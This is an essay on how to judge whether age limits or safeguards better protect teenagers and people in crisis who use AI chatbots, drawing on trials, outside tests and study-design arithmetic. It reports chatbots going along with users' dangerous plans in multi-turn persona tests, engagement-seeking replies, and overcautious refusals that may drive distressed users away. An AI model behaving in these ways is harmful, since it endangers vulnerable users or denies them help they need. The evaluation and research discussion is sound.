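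Anthropic has found the same weakness in its Claude models. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The figure was about 70% when the model continued real conversations that older models had begun. The two companies use different cases and graders, so these scores can't show which chatbot is safer.

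### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media, which wants an age limit of 18 for companion chatbots, tested ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. It rated the chatbot "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. Torney and Radesky supported the idea of a separate teenage version in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but they had not been able to test it when it launched.

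In an earlier test, reported in *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent risky prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to the model behind ChatGPT and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. It published the results in August 2025, before most of the safeguards described here, so they are more useful as a baseline than as an assessment of the current product. The prompts were also single questions, so the results give little evidence of how the model responds when a conversation gradually changes direction.

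The most detailed independent test of long conversations examined Replika. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine characters, including people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and a man from the misogynistic "incel" community. A clinical psychologist reviewed the characters. Each character made small talk with Replika before bringing up risky subjects, because a companion may respond differently to a new user than to a familiar one. A second program checked that every message suited the character.

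Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when characters with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten, and 56.2% when those with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol. Each of these two higher rates comes from a few dozen replies at most, and a language model graded the replies. Replika was mostly curious and caring, and hardly ever expressed disapproval. It often went along with dangerous plans in the same kindly tone it used elsewhere.

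These results can't be applied to ChatGPT, but outside researchers could use the same method to test it. They could run the same nine characters through its teenage and adult versions and publish every conversation. They could start with eating disorders, since both Replika and ChatGPT scored poorly on them.

### Teenagers the protections miss

The teenage version protects only the teenagers OpenAI can identify. According to the report described in the first section, the company's age prediction had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Adults can appeal if they are classified as teenagers, but teenagers have no reason to report the opposite mistake.

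Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, and the company has not said. They also ask how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

Snapchat's experience suggests that few families will use the controls. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Snap's chief executive said that about 200,000 parents used the app's parental controls, while it had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. Even if ten times that proportion of families linked their ChatGPT accounts, alerts would still not cover about nine in ten teenagers. The families who link accounts are probably the more attentive ones, yet in the Jed Foundation's survey, young people whose caregivers had not supported them were the most likely to talk to AI about their problems.

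OpenAI can reply that its main protections work without a parent's involvement. The teenage version is on by default, and the model suggests talking to trusted adults whether or not a parent has linked an account.

Families and professionals also disagree about when to alert parents. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, showed eight parents and 13 experts in child development real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. Parents tended to see high risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm, and preferred to alert parents only in a crisis. OpenAI's alerts are closer to what the experts wanted. This spares many teenagers an unwelcome conversation with a parent, but some parents will not learn of early warning signs they would have wanted to know about.

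### Randomised trials of chatbot use

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to different chatbots at random, so they can tell whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. They can't tell this from surveys.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial of this kind. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). This produced nine groups of about 109 people.

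The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. These results offer little support for assuming that a blander chatbot is safer.

The trial's most widely quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how much each person used the chatbot, so this finding, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused these differences. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show what would have happened to them without it.

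*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that changed the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations so that it did more or less to build a relationship with the user. The experiments involved 3,532 people, some of whom talked to the model over a month. Relationship-seeking versions made people more attached, and the moderately relationship-seeking ones had the strongest effect. The researchers found no benefit to people's mental or social health after a month.

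This is the best evidence so far that a company can reduce attachment by changing how a chatbot behaves. It also suggests that the average user would lose little if a chatbot did less to encourage attachment. The participants had not spent years with a companion, though, and Replika's users showed how badly attached users can take such a change.

A trial of a chatbot built for treatment had better results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. The developers had trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations, and staff monitored what it wrote. The trial therefore shows what a closely supervised chatbot can do for people who are unwell, but not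 how much any one safeguard contributed to the improvement. People on a waiting list also know they are not being treated, which can make a treatment look better than it is.

None of these trials randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with or without a particular safeguard, and none was designed to measure suicide attempts, which would require far more people or a much longer study.

### How much harm could better replies prevent?

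Graded replies are an intermediate measure, and some rough arithmetic shows how far they may be from the harm itself. Let c be the share of at-risk users whom a safeguard reaches, r the fall in poor replies and b the share of harm that poor replies cause. The share of harm that the safeguard prevents is then

e = c · r · b

This estimate uses 0.88 for c, because the age system misses 12% of minors, and 0.65 for r, the reported fall in poor replies about suicide. If poor replies caused all the harm, e would be 0.57, close to the 0.6 assumed in the first section. If they caused only 30% of it (an invented figure) and the rest came from lost sleep, isolation and attachment, e would be 0.17.

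The formula could also underestimate the benefit. A good reply might persuade someone to call a helpline about a crisis that had nothing to do with the chatbot, preventing harm that the formula leaves out. OpenAI's graders can't detect this benefit either, because they see the reply but not what the person did next.

The company can reasonably defend using graded replies. Suicide is rare, and it would be irresponsible to wait for a detectable change in deaths before improving the model. No trial is needed to know that a chatbot shouldn't confirm someone's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. These reasons justify making the change, but they don't establish how much good it did, which a lawmaker choosing between safeguards and an age limit needs to know.

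### A safeguard from a company that wants people to come back

Critics doubt that a company will do much to reduce an attachment it profits from. The Observer reports that mental health researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to introduce sexually explicit content and warned that it could intensify attachment among vulnerable users of all ages. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Adam Raine's family, told the newspaper that "the problem with GPT is attachment".

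OpenAI's own sample replies suggest the difficulty, because two of them end with questions that give the user a reason to keep typing to the chatbot. When a user says that they prefer talking to AI over people, the model encourages them to value human company, then asks what makes talking to it easier. The reply to the man frightened of aircraft also ends with a question. A therapist might ask the same questions, and ending a conversation with someone in distress could be cruel.

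Teenagers can also make ChatGPT sound warmer and more enthusiastic, even though the rules for under-18s are meant to keep it from encouraging dependence. Torney and Radesky point out that a warm voice may appeal to a teenager's emotions whatever the model says about itself.

OpenAI does not appear to put engagement first in every case. It reported its largest reduction in poor replies, about 80%, for emotional reliance, a problem that a company interested only in usage would have ignored. It also retired GPT-4o despite protests from some of its most devoted users. Lawsuits and the threat of an outright ban give it other reasons to act. But these pressures vary, and a smaller company that no regulator is watching may face none of them.

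The effect of break reminders would be easy to test. OpenAI could show them to a random half of the people in long sessions and publish how many stopped and whether they came back an hour later. It surely has the data to do this, but there appear to be no published figures.

### Caution that turns people away

A chatbot can also be too careful. One that refused to talk about suicide at all would be useless to a suicidal 15-year-old. According to OpenAI's documents, the model should avoid harmful details but recognise that a teenager may need support, and encourage contact with parents, teachers or counsellors. The title of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, describes a stricter policy if taken literally.

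Some of the rules carry this risk. Biometric Update reports that the company planned tighter restrictions on discussing suicide with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting". The restriction makes sense, because people have used fiction as a pretext to get dangerous information. But a teenager whose friend has died might write a story about it because they can't yet talk about it directly, and a refusal could lead them to think the subject is forbidden.

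OpenAI's main safety score would not reveal this problem. It measures only whether a reply avoids content the policy prohibits, so a chatbot that answered every sad message with only a phone number could get full marks. The company tests separately for needless refusals, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely. That is encouraging, but the improvement on harmless requests may not extend to messages from people seeking help.

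The parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals. For example, a character might slow the conversation down, ask the teenager to reflect or create some emotional distance. Similarly, OpenAI's safety summaries let the model be careful with the few people who have shown warning signs and behave normally with everyone else. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries.

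It is unknown how many distressed people leave because of the model's caution, and that number matters more when the safeguards achieve less. As in the section on drugs, total harm rises once the share of users who move to a riskier product exceeds e / (R − 1 + e), where e is the fraction by which the safeguards reduce harm for users who stay and R is how many times more harmful the other product is. If e is 0.17 and the alternative is twice as harmful, the safeguards do more harm than good once about 15% of users move to it. If the alternative is five times as harmful, the threshold is only 4%.

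## What kind of study would show which strategy works

To choose between access limits and safeguards, lawmakers need to know what happens to everyone a measure affects, including people who leave the service. A company can learn part of this by giving a new safeguard to randomly chosen users, but it can't see whether they switch to a rival's app or are admitted to hospital. Phone tracking and health records could provide that information. The biggest obstacle is that a trial needs about 140,000 people to detect a moderate fall in a rare harm.

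### What to measure

| What to measure | A figure that would show it | Where it could come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued access | Share still using the restricted product after six months | Phone tracking |
| Movement to other products | Share who now spend that time on another chatbot | Phone tracking |
| Danger of those products | Failures in identical simulated crises, and harm among people who moved | Outside tests, health records |
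| Help-seeking | Share who talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust | Surveys, health records |
| Benefits lost | Change in loneliness and sleep among people who quit | Surveys |
| Harm itself | Hospital treatment for self-harm or psychosis, and deaths | Health records |

The number of closed accounts is a poor guide even to how many people still have access. In Australia, some children who lost an account still ended up with one.

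Grading a chatbot's replies doesn't show what people do after reading them, and the grades depend on the test script. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Among chatbots without special instructions about teenagers, failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer. A company that tests its chatbot only on agreeable teenagers will therefore underestimate how often it fails.

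Such tests are still the quickest way to compare the dangers of different products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* ran 960 simulated crises on eight chatbot set-ups and counted the warning signs in each 20-turn conversation. Companion apps and general-purpose models differed significantly. But the simulated users were all Singaporean, and no simulation can show how often real people would come to harm.

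Amrit Kaur Purba and colleagues, whose analysis BMJ Group summarises, want studies of social media bans to measure school engagement and social connections as well as screen time. They also warn that teenagers shut out of social media may move to AI chat. A study of one product therefore also has to record use of others.

### Random assignment within one company

A company could choose by lottery which accounts get a new safeguard in January and which get it in July. A large difference in self-harm between the two groups over those six months would be strong evidence that the safeguard caused it. OpenAI has already helped run a randomised trial, in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT.

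A study should not withhold a safeguard that plainly works, such as refusing to give instructions for suicide. Often, though, nobody knows which version of a safeguard is better, so a company could compare break reminders after one hour with reminders after two, or an immediate helpline number with one that follows a few questions. It should also count how many people turn a safeguard off. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people of all ages tended to keep the settings they started with.

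To study quick effects, researchers can randomise when people see a feature as well as who sees it. The Huo Family Foundation (2026) is funding a project in which an app shows teenagers different social media designs at random times and asks about their mood during the day. This method would suit a study of break reminders, but not one of dependence, which builds up over months.

The main weakness of a company trial is that the company loses track of anyone who leaves. Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and 100 of those without the safeguard come to serious harm. In the other group, 1,000 users find the new replies cold and go elsewhere, including many of those in most danger. Sixty of them come to serious harm, as do 40 of the 9,000 who stay. The company would record a rate of 0.44% with the safeguard and 1% without it, although 100 people were harmed in each group and the safeguard had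 prevented nothing. To avoid this error, researchers have to count everyone in the group the lottery put them in, which means finding people who have closed their accounts.

### Comparing New York with other states

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's main new rules follow in July. For six months, researchers can compare minors in New York with minors in California and in states that have no such law. The estimate would be

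effect = (New York after − New York before) − (other states after − other states before)

If the share of teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support fell from 12% to 8% in New York and from 12% to 11% elsewhere (invented figures), the law's estimated effect would be a fall of 3 percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of national events, such as the release of a popular new chatbot or a frightening news story.

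Fewer states remain suitable for comparison. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. That is four more than LaCasse counts, probably because the two define such laws differently. From July 2027, researchers will no longer be able to treat California as a state without strict rules.

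A bigger problem is that companies may not change their products state by state. If OpenAI finds it cheaper to run one teenage version for the whole country, teenagers in Ohio will get New York's protections too. The comparison would then show no effect even if the law had made teenagers in both states safer. Researchers could check whether the product differs by opening test accounts in several states.

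They should also record how each company responds. If large companies remove features for minors while small ones exclude minors altogether, the overall estimate will combine the effects of the two strategies the study is meant to compare.

Deaths are too rare for a comparison like this to show an effect quickly. If 50 teenage suicides are expected in a state each year, chance alone could easily produce any number from 36 to 64, so a 20% fall could not be distinguished from chance. Surveys can measure more common outcomes, but the comparison also needs figures from before the law. A new survey of New York teenagers would have to run in December 2026 to collect them. National surveys such as RAND's provide earlier figures, but they probably include too few New Yorkers to replace a new survey.

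### Following people from app to app

With a participant's consent, a tracking app can record which other apps they open, when and for how long. If a 15-year-old stops using Character.AI on Tuesday and starts using PolyBuzz on Wednesday, the log will show both. Each year, another project funded by the Huo Family Foundation combines minute-by-minute phone records from about 1,200 people aged 10 to 17 with monthly questionnaires on depression and anxiety.

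Tracking software misses what a teenager does on an untracked laptop or old phone, and a VPN can disable it, as on iPhones in Ofcom's study. A log also shows that someone spent an hour on ChatGPT, but not whether they were doing algebra or describing a plan to hurt themselves. Participants could provide that information by sharing their chat histories, but fewer people will agree to that.

Teenagers who hide their chatbot use are the least likely to join a tracking study, because studies of minors normally need a parent's permission. Tracking studies are also too small to measure rare harms. If 0.5% of users come to serious harm each year, a study of 5,000 people would record about 25 cases a year.

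### Linking chatbot use to health records

Hospital and death records measure harm directly, and they cover people who have stopped answering questionnaires. With a user's consent, an independent body could match their chatbot account to their health records and remove their name before researchers saw the data. Australia's evaluation of its account ban includes linked health data, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*.

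Without such records, researchers often have to infer people's health from what they write online. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had started using companion chatbots with similar people who had not. The companion users began to write more about loneliness and suicide, but also more about other people. Someone who writes more about loneliness may have become lonelier or just more willing to talk about it.

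Records can also be misread. If a safeguard persuades suicidal people to see a doctor, recorded visits will rise, and an analyst could mistake the rise for a sign of harm. Researchers should therefore count injuries and deaths separately from requests for help. Many people who depend on a companion chatbot never see a doctor about it, so researchers would still need surveys to measure dependence.

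Consent is the other difficulty. A man who believes that a technology company is spying on him is unlikely to let it share his data, so the people with the most severe delusions may be missing from the study. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among those who consent, but the result may not apply to those who refuse.

### How the designs fit together

A single study could combine most of these methods. A company could randomly assign 140,000 consenting users to two groups, an independent body could link all of them to their health records, and 3,000 of them could also install a tracking app. Researchers could then compare the groups to see whether the safeguard made a difference, use the records to see whether people came to harm, and use the app to see where people went when they left. With 1,500 tracked users in each group, they could estimate the share who moved to another chatbot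 to within about 1.5 percentage points if the true share were 10%.

If replies improved but serious harm did not fall, the tracking data would help researchers explain why. Perhaps a fifth of users had moved to a worse app, or perhaps nearly everyone had stayed and the replies were never the main cause of harm. The state comparison could then show whether the result held once a law applied to every company, when users could less easily avoid the rules by switching apps.

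To compare the strategies directly, researchers would need three groups: people using the ordinary chatbot, people using one with safeguards, and people with no access. Families could volunteer for such a trial. Randomly blocking access for adults in crisis would be much harder to justify, because some would lose their main source of support. Evidence on restricting those adults' access will probably have to come from actual policy changes, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

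### How many people a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the share who come to harm without the measure and p₂ is the share who come to harm with it. The value of z₁ depends on how much risk researchers accept of finding a difference when the measure has no effect. At the usual 5%, or one trial in 20, z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

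The part in square brackets measures how much the two percentages vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference researchers hope to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people they need.

Suppose a safeguard reduces a yearly harm from 0.5% to 0.4%. The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The brackets contain 0.004975 + 0.003984 = 0.008959, and the squared difference is 0.001², or 0.000001. The study would therefore need about 70,000 people per group. The next table shows the group sizes for other cases.

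| Outcome | Without the measure | With it | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm in a year, all users | 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 |
| The same, when 71% keep access despite a limit | 0.5% | 0.471% | 900,000 |
| Serious harm in a year, high-risk users | 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| Intermediate measure, such as signs of dependence | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

The second row uses the share of Australian account holders who still had an account after three months, and assumes that the limit had no effect on them. Weak enforcement makes a limit less effective and much harder to evaluate.

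The last row helps explain why researchers prefer intermediate measures. Hardly any university could recruit 140,000 people, although one can recruit 6,400. OpenAI could recruit 140,000, since that is about 0.14% of the roughly 100 million people under 18 who use ChatGPT each week. If only one in ten agreed to take part (an invented figure), OpenAI would have to invite 1.4 million.

Studying people at higher risk is a good compromise. A trial among users who have already shown signs of crisis might need 13,400 people instead of 140,000. It would also need clinicians on call and an independent board with the power to stop the trial early, because a safeguard that backfired in this group could lead to deaths.

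### Trials of social media limits

The In Real Life (IRL) trial in Bradford, England, is a good model for research on teenagers. Its registration, Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools, with enrolment due to begin in September 2026. The trial randomly assigns whole year groups. For six weeks, pupils in half of them have an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The other pupils install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report on a standard questionnaire.

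The limits apply to a whole year group, so a pupil's classmates face them too. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* adds that the limits do not cover messaging apps such as WhatsApp, so friends can stay in touch. The organisers, Born in Bradford, are especially interested in pupils who already have symptoms of anxiety.

Assigning whole groups has a statistical cost, because pupils in the same year at the same school resemble one another. It multiplies the number of people a trial needs by

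1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. If the trial has 36 groups of 125 pupils and ρ is 0.01 (an invented value), the multiplier is 2.24. The 4,500 pupils then provide as much information as about 2,000 assigned one by one. That should be enough to detect a modest change in average anxiety. But at a yearly rate of 0.5%, only two or three pupils would come to serious harm during the six weeks.

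The results are due in spring or summer 2027, according to Born in Bradford's *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (2026). A chatbot trial could use the same approach, blocking some year groups from companion chatbots and giving others a chatbot with stronger safeguards.

The British government's own pilots were much less rigorous. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), from the government's technology department, DSIT, describes interviews with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. For a month in May 2026, some families limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some imposed a night-time curfew, some removed the apps, and a control group changed nothing. Many teenagers reported better sleep and concentration, but several felt cut off from friends who had no limits. Some got around the restrictions by using laptops, tablets and old phones.

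The researchers took families' preferences into account when assigning groups, so the groups were not random, and some participants switched to a rule they found easier. DSIT warns that the study was not designed to establish cause and effect. The government still said the results supported its plan to ban under-16s from social media, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026).

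That ban is due in spring 2027. The research charity Wellcome is spending £9.3 million on ten studies of it, which involve more than 300,000 young people, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026). Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) describes one that will question 4,000 children and their parents before and after the ban. All ten studies will use standard mental health scales so that researchers can compare their results, according to 许's *英国将投入930万英镑开展大规模社交媒体与心理健康研究* (2026), in a Chinese science newspaper.

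Victoria Goodyear, who leads one of the projects, told Science that comparing teenagers before and after the ban can establish cause and effect. That seems optimistic, because Britain's ban, like Australia's, will leave no unaffected group of the same age for comparison. Manchester's study partly addresses this problem because its families come from four long-running research projects. In one of these, researchers have followed children since before birth, so they can check whether a change in 2027 departs from a child's earlier trend. But Britain also plans to restrict certain chatbot functions, according to the Science Media Centre. If both measures start together, their effects will be hard to separate.

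### Trials of chatbots

Two recent trials changed people's chatbot use by random assignment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw more people in person. The trial found no significant effect on their mood or general wellbeing.

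Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely. But 76% of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the other group, so some of the difference may come from who replied. The participants were also volunteers who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Someone who relied on it every night might have refused to join or found stopping much harder.

The researchers blocked more than 30 AI assistants, which left participants few alternatives. A law that barred minors from one company's chatbot would leave them more alternatives, so its benefits could be smaller.

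The other trial increased chatbot use. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned in their registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, to ask half of a large French sample to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day for 28 days. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, among the 12,365 participants, the chatbot group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group and ate more meals alone. They still rated the conversations as pleasant.

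These results weaken the assumption that people are worse off when they stop using a chatbot, at least for the average adult. They provide little evidence about a suicidal teenager with nobody else to talk to. Even the French trial was far too small to measure effects on rare harms. If 0.5% of people came to serious harm each year, that would be about five of its participants during the 28 days. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of how often they used a chatbot.

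In another registered trial, *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) plan to teach some of 500 students how to use AI when they are struggling, and to track their feelings and grades for several months. The students come from only four classes, so if whole classes get the lessons, one good teacher could distort the result. In a separate registered trial, *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly*, Huang, Qie and Sun (2025) plan to give AI companions to older people in randomly chosen villages. This trial will also show whether the companions affect those people's neighbours.

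A British project funded by the Huo Family Foundation will ask about 400 children to wait six months longer for their first smartphone and compare them with 400 who don't. It will follow both groups for two years and cover their use of AI. It is one of the few planned studies of children who have not yet formed a habit. No registered trial appears to compare an age limit on chatbots directly with better safeguards.

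### Access to data and review clauses

Companies hold most of the data these studies need, and they have good reason to be cautious because conversations are private and a trial that found harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments achieved little and that a lack of public data delayed action. It recommends that chatbot laws require companies to be transparent and open to independent oversight.

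Such a law could start by requiring each company to report monthly, without identifying anyone, how many users in each state and age group it had excluded, how many had appealed and how often each safeguard had operated. The company would also publish the date of every major change to its safeguards, so that researchers could look for effects. Approved researchers could study individuals using linked records on a secure system, but would see conversations only if users had agreed.

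Rules that protect users' privacy can also make it harder to study people whom an age check turned away. New York, for example, generally requires companies to delete the data from these checks. Companies could still keep totals of how many people passed, failed or gave up.

JCOTS also recommends that lawmakers review a chatbot law's effects after passing it. A review clause should specify the outcomes to measure and the review date, and provide funding for a survey before the law starts so that reviewers have a baseline for comparison. An automatic expiry date would be riskier. Serious harm is rare enough that two years of data might be inconclusive, and a law that worked could lapse for lack of proof.

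### Results that would count for and against each strategy

Supporters of each strategy can find something encouraging in almost any result unless they commit in advance to how they will interpret it. The table lists proposed criteria for doing so. "Serious harm" means hospital treatment for self-harm or psychosis, or death by suicide, including among people who no longer use the product.

The threshold is a 20% fall, such as from 0.5% to 0.4%. A study counts against a strategy only if its margin of error rules out a fall that large, which a small study can't do. With 70,000 people in each group, the margin is about 0.07 percentage points, so a finding of no difference would rule out a fall of 0.1 points. The table also includes a follow-up six months after people lose access, because early distress may fade. For adults in crisis, limiting access means either locking them out of the chatbot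 once the company detects the crisis or banning a whole type of service, as Illinois did with AI therapy.

| Group and strategy | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors: access limit | Serious harm falls by at least 20% among all minors the limit covers. Fewer children start using companion chatbots. After six months, those who quit are no lonelier and seek help at least as often. | The study rules out a 20% fall in serious harm. Most existing users keep access or move to chatbots that do worse in simulated crises. Those who quit are still lonelier after six months. |
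| Minors: safeguards | Serious harm falls by at least 20%, even counting minors whom the company mistakes for adults. Fewer minors depend on the chatbot. | Replies improve, but the study rules out a 20% fall in serious harm. Dependence grows, or the heaviest users move to riskier products. |
| Adults in crisis: access limit | Serious harm falls by at least 20%. People who lose access turn to a crisis line, a doctor or a friend more often than similar people who keep it. | The study rules out a 20% fall in serious harm. People who lose access get no more human help, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. |
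| Adults in crisis: safeguards | Serious harm falls by at least 20%, even counting people who leave. More people get help from a person. | Replies improve, but the study rules out a 20% fall in serious harm. People talk to the chatbot for longer and put off seeking care. |
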